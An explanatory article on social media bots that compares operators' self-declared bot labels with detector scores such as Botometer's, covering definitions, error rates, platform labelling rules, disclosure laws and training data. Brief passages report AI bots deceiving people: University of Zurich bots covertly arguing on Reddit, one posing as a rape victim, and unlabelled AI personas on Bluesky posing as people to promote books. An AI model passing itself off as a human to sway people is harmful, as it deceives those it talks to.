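# Self-declared bots and detected bots: how bot labels and classifier scores are produced, and why they disagree

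## What counts as a bot, and how an account comes to be called one

A bot, or automated account, is a social media account for which software carries out some or all of the posts or other actions, such as likes, follows and replies. Some bots post weather warnings or newspaper headlines, some moderate forums, and some flood political debates with copies of one message. A self-declared bot is one whose operator has disclosed that it is automated, through a platform label, a line in the profile or an entry in a public list.

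A detected bot is an account that a classifier has scored above a chosen threshold, whether or not the account is automated. The classifier is a program trained on examples of human and automated accounts, and its bot score runs from 0 (like the humans in the examples) to 1 (like the bots). The best-known classifier is Botometer, a free Indiana University web service that began scoring Twitter accounts in 2014. Its daily use collapsed in mid-2023, when Twitter, now X, restricted access to its data. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports that the service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies past scores.

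Declarations and scores often disagree. Botometer could easily have classified an account that posts earthquake alerts as human, even if its operator had labelled it as automated. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports a May 2019 test in which Botometer classified as human 60.7% of the bots in Botwiki, a public catalogue of mostly self-declared bots.

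A classifier can also label a person as a bot. In July 2017, a woman who followed the account of the CDU, the German conservative party, asked @Microsoft for help with her Microsoft account. It was the only tweet she ever sent, and by May 2022 she still had no reply. Botometer counted her as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it did the same with any new account after a single tweet, giving it a score close to the maximum.

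Some of this is plain error by the classifier. Some of it comes from the word "bot".

### Competing definitions

People who build bot detectors and people who criticise them define "bot" differently. Botometer's makers use a broad definition. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) describe accounts "controlled in part by algorithms" that can post and interact automatically. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, define bots as fully automated accounts. For Gallwitz and Kreil, a social bot must be automated and pretend to be a person, and somebody must be using it to manipulate public opinion. Bot Sentinel, another detection service, does not require automation. Its founder, Christopher Bouzy, trains it to find "problematic accounts" that harass people or spread disinformation, whether a person or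 a program runs them.

The same account can be a bot under some of these four definitions and not under others. The European–Mediterranean Seismological Centre has run @LastQuake since 2012. *A social bot in support of crisis communication*, by Bossu, Corradini and colleagues, describes it as a bot for rapid earthquake information plus staff who answer users' questions by hand. That makes it a hybrid account, which much of the literature calls a "cyborg". It is a bot by the definition of Botometer's makers but not by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's, since people write some of the posts. It is not a social bot in Gallwitz and Kreil's sense, because it deceives nobody, although its operators call it one in the title of their paper. It is also not the kind of account Bot Sentinel is meant to find.

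Other definitions also have problems. *Exploring social bots* (2024) defines a bot as an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others, which is sensible but doesn't specify how much automation is enough. The German draft State Media Treaty, as Kreil (2019) quotes it, required a disclosure whenever a program posted from an account that looked like a person's, even if the person had written the post and only scheduled it. LOAD, a German NGO whose overview of the draft Kreil translated, asked whether scheduling a single tweet would be enough to make someone a social bot.

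"Social bot" is probably the worst of these terms. In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017), Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues reviewed 103 papers and found that some authors use it for any account run by an algorithm, some for programs that simulate human communication, and some define social bots as adversarial. Botometer's makers have also used the term in different ways. *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures* (2019) is about "deceptive social bots", automated or semi-automated accounts that impersonate humans, which is much narrower than their 2024 wording. The narrow sense, an automated account that passes for a person, is more useful because "automated account" already covers the rest.

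Does the choice matter in practice? Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, say that it matters a great deal when someone tests a detector. Suppose the makers count hybrid accounts as bots and the tester counts them as humans. Every hybrid that the detector flags then goes down as a false alarm, although the detector did what its makers intended. They accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of just this kind of labelling, and of changing criteria within one study. (Two of the critics, Yang and Menczer, helped to build Botometer.)

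Definitions of a bot do differ, but unless the people who checked Botometer's results missed a lot of automation, that difference explains only a few of the false alarms they found. Gallwitz and Kreil examined 121 accounts that another study, of vaccine tweets, had counted as bots because of their Botometer scores. They found no sign of automation in 116, and the other five were automated but harmless. Botometer was therefore right about none of the 121 under their own strict definition and about five under its makers' wide one. Botometer's makers also suggested that some of the German politicians Rauchfleisch and Kaiser studied might be using a degree of automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one who fitted that description, a woman whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter.

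### Automated, declared, deceptive, harmful

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one asks separately whether software acts for the account, whether the operator has said so, whether the account passes for something it is not, and whether it does harm. Stieglitz and colleagues already separate imitation of humans from intent. All the combinations below occur or easily could.

| Account | Automated | Declared | Deceptive | Harmful |
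|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot | yes | yes | no | no |
| A person whose Facebook posts also go out on Twitter | partly | no | no | no |
| A spam bot that posts the same message over and over | yes | no | no | yes |
| A bot that researchers built to see whether a platform would notice it | yes | no | yes | hardly |
| A bot that copies a real user's profile to slip past a platform's defences | yes | no | yes | yes |
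| A sockpuppet: a false identity, with a person at the keyboard | no | no | yes | often |
| The woman with one tweet | no | no | no | no |

Some bots, such as Reddit's AutoModerator, operate openly. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) put its output at more than 600 million comments since July 2015, so many that they left it out of most of their analysis. Spam bots can do harm without deceiving people. As Stieglitz and colleagues point out, a human reader sees at once that they are bots, but they are still a nuisance. Sockpuppets are deceptive but not always automated. Journalists in Germany found a network of them boosting the engagement numbers of politicians from the AfD, a far-right party, and even a perfect detector of automation would not have flagged the ones that people ran by hand.

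Harm is the hardest trait to judge, because a bot built with good intentions can still cause it. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple bots, designed to be neutral, began spreading low-credibility information after several months of contact with other accounts.

Everyday usage doesn't distinguish between the columns, and neither do the platforms. In a post on its company blog, Twitter called a couple of bots "delightful" and announced a label for good ones, then described the bots its integrity team deals with as generally fake accounts created to manipulate people. A reader told only that "20% of these accounts are bots" can't tell which column the 20% refers to.

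### What a declaration establishes, and what a score does

A declaration is a statement by the operator. It is good evidence of automation, since few people have a reason to pose as machines. Few is not none, though. According to First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, BBC reporters looked into some apparent bots that were cheering for Brexit and found real people, a few of whom were posting scraps of broken code as a joke. A declaration also leaves open how much of the work the software does, and it has no bearing on harm. From a missing declaration almost nothing follows. An operator who wants to deceive will not make one, and a person who has linked two apps will not think of it. (How platforms set their labels, and who may set them, makes a further difference.)

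A classifier score measures how closely an account resembles known bots. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, the paper that introduced Botometer under its first name, offered to evaluate how far an account "exhibits similarity to the known characteristics of social bots". Those characteristics come from accounts that somebody labelled earlier. The classifier compares an account's posting times, wording, contacts and other features with theirs. An orderly earthquake feed may look quite unlike the spammers in such a collection, and a nearly empty account may look a lot like them. The comparison uses no direct evidence of who or what is posting. The score by itself is also not a probability that the account is automated, although Yang and colleagues found that users very commonly read it as one.

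Accounts are also called bots because other users label them that way. Botometer's website let visitors label an account they had looked up as bot, cyborg or human, and add a reason. Elmas analysed 5,710 of these responses, of which 3,528 were "human". Of the reasons given for "human", 88% were based on identity or ownership, such as "this is my account" or "I know her". The reasons for "bot" were mostly inferences from behaviour, such as the posting rate, repeated content or political posts, and only 7.5% mentioned that the account declared itself a bot. Accusers therefore relied mostly on the same sort of outward evidence as the classifier, though they sometimes used evidence unavailable to a classifier that scores each account separately, above all several accounts acting together.

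Crowd labeling is more formal on Reddit, where users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" and two public ranking sites count the votes. Sun and colleagues accepted accounts with at least ten votes as bots, which gave them 3,389. They expect that they missed many covert bots, which tend to delete themselves before they receive ten votes.

### Error measures and the base rate

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need accounts already labeled as bot or human. They treat these labels as correct and call them the ground truth. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports that Botometer, at the best threshold its makers could find, flagged 15% of humans as bots and missed 11% of bots, with human annotators' labels as the ground truth. Given 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, a detector with those error rates would wrongly flag 135 humans and miss 11 bots.

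| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 89 (true positives) | 11 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Humans | 135 (false positives) | 765 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions from this table:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of bots among all accounts: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of humans whom the detector flags: 135 / 900 = 15%.
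- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of bots that it flags: 89 / 100 = 89%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 89 / 224, or about 40%.

The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that the detector flags, which here is 15%. People confuse it with the share of flagged accounts that are human, which here is 60%. The second figure is higher because there are nine humans for every bot, so the detector flags more humans than bots.

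With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The same detector has a precision of 86% when half the accounts are bots, but below 6% when one in a hundred is. Even a much better detector, with a false positive rate of 2% and the same 89% recall, has low precision when bots are this rare. Among 1,000 accounts, ten of them bots, it catches about nine bots and flags about twenty humans, for a precision of 31%. Flagged accounts are mostly bots only when the false positive rate $f$ is smaller than $r\,b/(1-b)$, where $r$ is recall and $b$ is the base rate, the proportion of accounts that are bots. When bots are rare, this means roughly that the false positive rate has to be lower than the base rate.

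The same arithmetic also distorts estimates of how common bots are. If researchers reported the share of accounts in the table that the detector flagged, they would estimate 22.4% bots, more than twice the true share. In a population with no bots, they would estimate 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil add that choosing the threshold that makes the fewest errors requires knowing the base rate, which is often what researchers are trying to measure. This objection holds for a raw count of flagged accounts, but it is weaker when researchers check a sample by hand and correct the count.

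Papers on detectors often report none of these fractions and give the ROC-AUC instead. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human (ties count half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Since recall depends only on the bots and the false positive rate only on the humans, the ratio of bots to humans does not affect the AUC.

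ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of bots in the test data, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers but can mislead anyone who wants to use one. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser showed this by resampling their combined test data, which were about 40% bots, to contain 15%, an estimate for Twitter as a whole. With the same classifier and the same accounts, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.85, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, dropped from 0.77 to 0.50.

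## How bot labels are set and what they tell you

Someone switches a platform label on, so it needs no threshold or test data. How reliable it is depends on who set it, whether the platform required them to, and whether anyone checked the account afterwards. On Mastodon, a user can set the label by ticking a box, while on Wikipedia a committee has to approve the bot.

| Platform | Who sets the label | Compulsory? | Does it name the operator? | Who checks |
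|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, ordinary bots | The operator | Yes for bots on X's programming interface, though X's documents disagree | Yes, by a link to a second account | No routine check that X describes |
| X, chatbots for businesses | X, on creation | Automatic | Yes | X |
| Reddit | Reddit, after registration or on its own initiative | Yes | To Reddit, if the developer registers | Reddit |
| Bluesky | The operator | No | No | Nobody |
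| Mastodon | The operator | No, but servers have their own rules | No | The server's administrators, if anyone |
| Wikipedia (English) | A senior volunteer, after a review | Yes | Yes | A group of volunteers |

### Who sets the label

X's rules are the hardest to determine. In March 2020, Twitter, as X was then called, began requiring developers to "clearly indicate" which accounts were bots and who ran them, according to Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020). It had no bot label yet. It began testing one in September 2021, and Silicon UK's *Twitter Introduces Labels For ‘Good’ Bots* reports that developers in the test could leave it off. Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022) reports that Twitter made the label available to everyone who ran a bot in February 2022.

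An operator can set the label in a minute or two. According to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots*, a how-to guide from a software vendor, the operator opens the bot's settings, chooses "Automation" and then "Managing account", picks the account that runs the bot, and logs in to that account with its password. The profile then shows the label and a link to the managing account. The operator can turn the label off from the same settings. The login proves that whoever set the label controls both accounts, but not that the labeled account is automated or that a person uses the managing account.

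X is inconsistent about whether bots must display the label. X's *About automated account labels*, a help page, says the company's automation rules require bots to display labels and stay connected to a human-run account. Further down, it says the label appears once an account "accepts the invitation to our test group", which seems to be wording left over from 2021. X's *Automation rules* (2026) cover spam, replies and direct messages but don't mention the label, even after an update in April. X's *Developer Policy* requires operators to make clear what a bot account is and who is responsible for it, and recommends doing so in the profile. Only X's guidelines for developers are clear about the label. They require a bot that uses the API, the interface through which software reads and writes posts, to switch on the label, disclose itself in the profile and link to a human-managed account.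 The label is therefore probably compulsory for these bots, but an operator who had read only the automation rules could miss the requirement in good faith.

All of this concerns bots that use the API. X bans automation that works by scripting its website and threatens permanent suspension for it, so operators who do this have nothing to gain from a label. These bots are also the hardest to find. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2018 that it would be difficult to identify bots that use scripts to look human, Silicon UK reported. X classes automated accounts that break its developer policy as inauthentic and reserves the right to audit a developer once a year, but its documents describe no routine check of who has switched on the label.

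Since August 2026, X has had one kind of bot account that is always labelled. Hutchinson (2026), in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, reported that businesses can create accounts to take bookings and answer questions about orders. Such an account has no password or login. It acts only through a digital key held by the developer's software, and X labels it "Automated by @owner" from the start. This label is about as reliable as a bot label can be, although a person could still write the messages and send them with the key.

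Reddit labels both self-declared and detected bots. Chief executive Steve Huffman announced the [App] label on 25 March 2026, and it has appeared on account profiles since 31 March. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions, "Developer Platform App" for programs built with Reddit's own tools and "App" for other permitted automation. Developers can register to get the label, but Reddit also applies it to accounts it has identified as automated. It began by notifying those accounts and asking their owners to register. Researchers who collect accounts marked "App" therefore can't tell from the label whether the owner declared the account or Reddit detected it.

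The label can also end up on a person. PPC Land (2026) points out that a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores could receive it even if they wrote every comment and cast every vote by hand in a browser. Huffman promised users that if they see the label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person" (quoted in Social Media Today), but he acknowledged this grey area in replies to users. To address it, Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for their automation and for themselves.

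On Bluesky, operators decide whether to label their accounts as bots. The app added a setting for automated accounts in March 2026, with version 1.119, and Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026) reported that the label appears on posts as well as on the profile. Operators can also set the label with a few lines of code. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, a tutorial for the open protocol on which Bluesky runs, has the developer write the value "bot" into the account's profile record and recommends this as best practice. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), which are older than the setting, prohibit impersonation and deceptive accounts but do not require operators to label bots.

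Mastodon is a network of servers that different people run under different rules. Its profile settings include a box marked "This is an automated account". Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, an unofficial guide, calls it polite to tick the box when no human monitors the account. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* allows bots on that server to reply only to posts that tag them, and forbids them to keep answering every later reply in the thread. Some other servers ban bots.

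Wikipedia is much stricter than any of these. On the English edition, someone who wants to run a bot files a public request describing its task. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group review the request, usually after a trial run. If they approve it, a "bureaucrat", a volunteer who can change account rights, grants the bot flag. The bot edits from its own account, with a user page that names the operator. The flag also keeps the bot's edits out of the default list of recent changes, where they would crowd out everyone else's. A flag on Wikipedia therefore means that other people have examined what the program does. But editors may use semi-automated tools from their ordinary accounts without a flag.

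### How much automation, and what a missing label means

A bot label is either on or off, but an account can be automated to any degree. X's assurance that users who see the label "know the account is not human-run" is therefore too strong. @LastQuake, for example, posts automated earthquake alerts, but its staff answer questions by hand. With the label on, users might wrongly think that no person will read their replies, and with it off, they might think that a person typed the alerts. Mastodon's developer documentation more carefully defines its flag as indicating an account that *may* perform automated actions, may go unmonitored, or identifies as a robot. *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a proposal for the protocol under Bluesky, would replace the on/off switch with a public record of what an AI agent can do. Users could then distinguish an agent that only reads from one that posts,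 though the record would still depend on operators being honest.

A missing label doesn't show that a person runs the account, because the operator may have disclosed the bot somewhere else. astral100, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model and blogs about bots on Bluesky, describes an account called ComradeClaw that posts about worker cooperatives. Its profile text called it an "autonomous bot", but it had no bot label, so a program that read only the label field would have recorded it as undeclared.

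No Twitter account could carry the label before September 2021, and Bluesky's app had no setting for it before March 2026, so the absence of a label in older data carries no information. Operators can also remove a label, so a list of labelled accounts is reliable only for the day it was collected. A check of whether an account has declared itself should cover the label, the profile text and the public lists of bots, and should record the date.

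### Labels for AI content are something else

Platforms have recently added separate labels for AI-generated content or personas. These are easy to confuse with bot labels, which mark automated accounts. A weather bot can run without AI by filling numbers into a fixed sentence. AI-generated text can also come from an account that isn't automated, as when a person pastes a chatbot's answer into a reply.

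X was planning a "Made with AI" label for posts in February 2026, alongside its automation label. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, remarked that much of the text from language models on X comes from real people who use the models to communicate, and not from bots, as reported in PiunikaWeb's *X to roll out Made with AI labels to tackle AI-generated spam* (2026). If Bier is right, counting AI-written posts would be a poor way to count bots. (Detectors that look for machine-written text run into the same problem.)

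Reddit deliberately treats bot labeling and AI-written content as separate matters. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that the company has no plans for now to act on posts that people write with AI. Individual communities can set their own rules. On Mastodon, by contrast, ticking the bot box is voluntary, but the *Community Standards* tell users to be open about AI-generated content and prohibit accounts that post mainly or only such content. Those standards would allow an automated account that reposts headlines but not a hand-run gallery of AI pictures.

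Instagram's rule of August 2026 covers AI-generated influencers, which are characters who don't exist. Bell (2026), in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*, reported that the app will show these accounts to fewer people unless they are clearly labelled, but that the rule won't affect other low-quality AI content. A person may choose the pictures, write the captions and publish the posts. Such an account is deceptive without its label, but it isn't a bot in the sense of an automated account, so researchers can't treat Instagram's label as a list of bots.

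### What the law requires

Three laws come up often in discussions of bot disclosure, and all of them are narrower than people tend to assume.

California's bot law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to get them to buy something or to influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. The law defines a bot as an account where a person is responsible for none or almost none of the actions or posts, so most hybrid accounts fall outside it. It applies only on platforms with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States, and puts no duty on the platforms themselves.

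These limits exclude a lot of bot activity. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had tested whether AI bots could change people's minds about divisive topics on Reddit, without telling the people the bots argued with. The bots ran 13 accounts, one posing as a rape victim. California's law would hardly have applied to them, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election.

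Germany's State Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag), in force since November 2020, applies regardless of motive. If a program controls an account that looks like a person's and automatically creates and sends posts, each post must carry a readable notice that it is automated. Social networks must make sure these notices appear. A bot with a logo and an obviously institutional name needs no notice, because its account doesn't look like a person's. The treaty also counts sending text that someone prepared beforehand as automatic "creation", so the concern that the NGO LOAD raised about the draft, that scheduling a single tweet might make someone a social bot, was never fully resolved.

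The newest of these rules is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists four areas it covers: AI systems that interact with people, systems that generate synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The first area is the most relevant to social media bots. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

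The Act's transparency duties went ahead on 2 August 2026 with one exception. There has been some confusion about the dates because the EU postponed other parts of the Act that July in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which moved many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains the exception, which is that the package gives providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in a machine-readable format. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to go back and mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, and that the European Commission adopted guidelines on the article on 20 July.

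The Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules people wrote for it. This leaves out many bots, such as those that post headlines, send earthquake alerts or repost a hashtag. A spam bot with a hundred canned messages would probably fall outside Article 50 for the same reason. A bot that uses a language model to answer strangers is covered. A bot that publishes AI-written text on public affairs may also need a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

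### How many operators comply

Nobody seems to know what share of the automated accounts that should carry a bot label actually do, on any of the big platforms. Labeled accounts are easy to count, but calculating this compliance rate also requires finding the undeclared bots, either with a detector or by checking accounts by hand, and both methods produce errors.

X's developer policy also forbids anyone who uses its API or content from publishing research that measures or tries to identify violations of X's policies, unless X agrees in writing. Leaving a bot unlabelled is a violation, so someone who used the API to calculate how many bots comply with the labelling rule would need X's permission to publish the result. Researchers who apply for data under the EU's Digital Services Act have a separate route.

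*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) examined posts on 50 Mastodon servers and found that self-declared bots had written 19.38% of them, with a high of 45.65% on one server. That is a large share for a voluntary label, and it shows that plenty of operators do tick the box. The share of accounts may be much lower, though, because bots can post far more than people do. The figure also doesn't show how many operators left the box empty. The study found that 13 of the 50 servers banned bots in their published policies, yet all 50 contained posts by bot accounts. Either the administrators of those 13 tolerated bots that openly broke the rules, or the posts came from other servers in the network.

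The only figure that resembles a compliance rate comes from astral100, which wrote that roughly 59% of the agents it had tracked on Bluesky used the bot label. This is weak evidence, because the post gives no sample size and doesn't explain how the agents were chosen. Labelled agents are the easiest to find, so the true rate could be much lower. The figure also covers only AI agents, not simpler bots. At the start of the post, 59% is the share of agents with a label, but near the end it is the share that have a label, interact only when invited and provide value. Both can't be correct, because the post describes another account that has the label and spams people. In addition, astral100 declares an interest, as it is developing its own system for labelling accounts by their behaviour. At most, the post shows that by mid-2026 some agents on Bluesky were using the label and others were not.

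Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) reports that the company's test covered 532 labelled bots and that the company detected about 25 million accounts a month that it suspected of being automated or spam. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about two in 100,000, but this ratio doesn't measure willingness to comply, because the test was open only to developers whom Twitter had picked and because people can run spam accounts by hand.

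### Who declares, and who doesn't

Declared bots are an unusual sample of bots, and hundreds of labelled accounts can amount to a handful of independent examples. Twitter's test is an extreme case. The 532 accounts belonged to ten volunteers, all developers who already had a relationship with the company. Around 500 were made by one of them, Andrei Taraschuk, a software engineer in Colorado whose bots post paintings, so a study of labelled bots at that point would mostly have covered his. Something similar may be happening on Bluesky, where astral100 mentions a single project with 82 openly disclosed AI accounts.

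The operators in Twitter's test had good reasons to want a label. Taraschuk didn't want people who followed the Monet bot to think they were following Monet. Hannah Kolbeck runs a bot that reminds people to add image descriptions for users who can't see the images, and some people it replied to had asked whether it had a life. Another bot Twitter cited as an example posted New York vaccine appointments to 160,000 followers. Each of these bots does one job in public and loses nothing when people learn that it is a bot. Twitter's product manager, Dante Clemons, said she had focused on such accounts because they could change how people think about bots.

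Other operators may have a reason not to label their bots. In May 2026 the Bluesky user astral100 documented a group of accounts that presented themselves as people, including a nurse with a cat and a divorced father who hikes, and made small talk with one another. astral100 reported that the accounts were AI bots, that none had a bot label, and that one was selling AI-generated books on Amazon. If the group was meant to make the books look popular with real readers, labeling every account as a bot would have defeated that purpose.

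Platform rules also make harmful bots less likely to carry a label. Reddit labels the automation it permits and removes the rest, which by its own count averages 100,000 accounts a day, so a harmful bot there is supposed to be removed rather than labeled. X prohibits bots that pose as humans, and an operator who broke that rule would be unlikely to add a label.

Harmful bots can be much rarer among labelled bots than among bots in general. Suppose a platform has 1,000 bots, of which 300 are harmful, and that 60% of the harmless bots declare themselves but only 5% of the harmful ones do. Then 420 harmless and 15 harmful bots carry a label. About 3% of the declared bots are harmful, compared with about half of the undeclared ones. Someone who looked only at labelled bots would estimate that 3% of all bots are harmful, when the true share is 30%. A detector trained on the labelled bots would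 learn to recognise art feeds and weather alerts, but might miss a bot posing as a nurse.

Bot labels don't perfectly separate harmless bots from nuisances. Operators of harmless bots sometimes have reasons not to declare them, especially where the label names the operator. Kolbeck worried that linking Editing the Gray Lady, a bot that tweets whenever *The New York Times* changes a headline, to its operator's personal account could expose the operator to harassment. Some declared bots, meanwhile, are a nuisance. Curation Lab, which had a bot label and a profile that called it an autonomous AI agent, searched Bluesky for art and posted a template critique every two minutes, each one twice. It wrote that the lighting in Gisèle Freund's photographic portrait of Frida Kahlo "could be more dramatic". It had 12 followers after 1,249 posts, and its website sold crypto tokens.

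## Collecting the labelled accounts that train a detector

Declared bots are too few and too unusual to train a detector alone, so developers also have to find undeclared bots, and human accounts for comparison. The classifier learns whatever features separate the bot examples from the human ones, so mislabelled or skewed examples produce a detector with the same errors and skew.

Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) call the lack of ground truth a critical issue in *Botometer 101*, a tutorial on the tool. They write that people disagree over what counts as a bot and that even experienced researchers cannot classify some accounts. They argue that using the labels as a stand-in for the truth can still produce a workable tool, because the datasets include many typical bots.

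### Where Botometer's examples came from

Version 4 of Botometer learned from 14 datasets, which the tutorial lists:

| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| pronbots | 17,882 | 0 | Spam bots that link to pornographic sites |
| cresci-stock | 7,102 | 6,174 | Signs of coordination in tweets about stocks |
| cresci-17 | 7,049 | 2,764 | Various methods |
| gilani-17 | 1,090 | 1,413 | Human annotators |
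| vendor-purchased | 1,087 | 0 | Fake followers that researchers bought |
| kaiser | 875 | 499 | Politicians as humans, plus a set of bots |
| varol-icwsm | 733 | 1,495 | Human annotators |
| botwiki | 698 | 0 | Self-declaration |
| astroturf | 505 | 0 | Human annotators |
| cresci-rtbust | 353 | 340 | Human annotators |
| botometer-feedback | 139 | 380 | Human annotators |
| political-bots | 62 | 0 | Human annotators |
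| midterm-2018 | 0 | 7,459 | Human annotators |
| celebrity | 0 | 5,918 | Celebrities as humans |
| Total | 37,575 | 26,442 | |

The 698 self-declared bots come from Botwiki. They include accounts that post generative art or announce world holidays, according to *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023), which describes most of these datasets. The Botwiki labels are probably the most accurate in the table, but they cover only bots whose operators were willing to disclose the automation.

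Researchers paid online vendors for fake followers and labelled every account they received as a bot. The purchase proves that someone sells the account's follows, which is good evidence of deception but weaker evidence of automation.

Other bots come from known operations. Josh Russell, an outside investigator, found the 62 political bots, which one person ran to amplify right-wing influence in the United States. The original cresci-2017 collection includes accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014, advertised an app called Talnts, or spammed links to Amazon products. Bots from one operation tend to look alike, so a thousand of them may be little more useful for training than one. Coordination is also an imperfect sign of automation, since people can post the same thing at the same time when asked.

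Botometer's earliest examples came from trap accounts, or honeypots, although the version 4 table doesn't list them. Researchers set up Twitter accounts to attract spammers and recorded the accounts that approached them. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* describes a first training set of about 15,000 bots caught this way and 16,000 humans. Traps catch bots that approach strangers, so they would rarely catch a weather bot. The trapped examples also become outdated. When Botometer's makers tested the trap-trained classifier on newer accounts that people had labelled by hand, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85. After they added the newer accounts to the training data, the trapped bots typically scored around 0.9 and the newer bots only around 0.6.

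Celebrities and politicians are convenient examples of human accounts because their identities are public. But an assistant with scheduling software may run a celebrity's account, and famous people have far more followers than most users. The table also includes more than 11,000 humans labelled by annotators, so the classifier also trains on ordinary people.

### What this mix teaches a classifier

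The pornographic spam bots make up 48% of the bot examples, and the self-declared bots make up 1.9%. The three largest sets together account for 85%.

A single classifier trained on the whole table could call every Botwiki account human and still catch 98% of the bots, but it would miss almost half of them if it failed to catch the pornographic spammers. Training would therefore favour features that identify those spammers. Hays and colleagues describe them as accounts that tweet infrequently and link to pornographic sites, and no humans were collected alongside them. The simplest way to tell them from celebrities would be a rule such as "few tweets and few followers means bot".

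Such a rule would work well on these data and badly elsewhere. It could explain why Botometer classifies nearly empty accounts as bots, though the table alone isn't enough to prove that this dataset is the cause. Version 4 reduces the imbalance by training a separate classifier for each type of bot, so that spammers don't outweigh the other types, but this doesn't add the kinds of declared bots missing from the table.

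Version 4 uses only the human accounts from the midterm-2018 dataset and leaves out its 42,446 bots, which is more bots than the entire table contains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some datasets conflict because different people labelled them by different standards. For BotometerLite, a faster version of the tool, they kept only five of eight candidate datasets.

### How reliable human annotators are

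Many of the remaining labels come from people who looked at a profile and judged whether the account was a bot. For the varol-icwsm set, Botometer's makers drew 3,000 accounts, 300 from each tenth of their earlier classifier's score range, and labelled them with the help of four volunteers. The annotators saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise instructions. They could answer "human", "bot" or "undecided", and the researchers dropped the undecided accounts. This removes the hardest cases from the training data and from any later test that uses the same accounts.

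Where two annotators judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 58%. The annotators had covered about two-fifths of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* takes these results as grounds for "high confidence" in the labels, which seems generous. Agreement was also lower among accounts with high bot scores than among those with low ones, so the labels were shakiest for the accounts that matter most to a bot detector.

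More annotators don't necessarily solve this. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes the MISBOT dataset, for which 315 people each labelled 1,000 accounts. The researchers hid 20 accounts with known answers among them. The 300 annotators who passed this check got 94% of the known accounts right on average, but agreement between annotators was only 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for larger groups. Annotators evidently do well on the clear cases that researchers choose as checks but are much less consistent on the other accounts.

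Clearer instructions can also introduce errors. *TwiBot-20* (2021), which presents a dataset of Twitter accounts, gave annotators a list of signs of a bot: unoriginal or irrelevant tweets, highly automated activity, and links that promote phishing or commercial offers. Five people judged each account, and at least four had to agree. But only the second sign concerns automation. A person who posts unoriginal advertisements by hand shows the other two, so four annotators could follow the criteria and still agree to label that person a bot.

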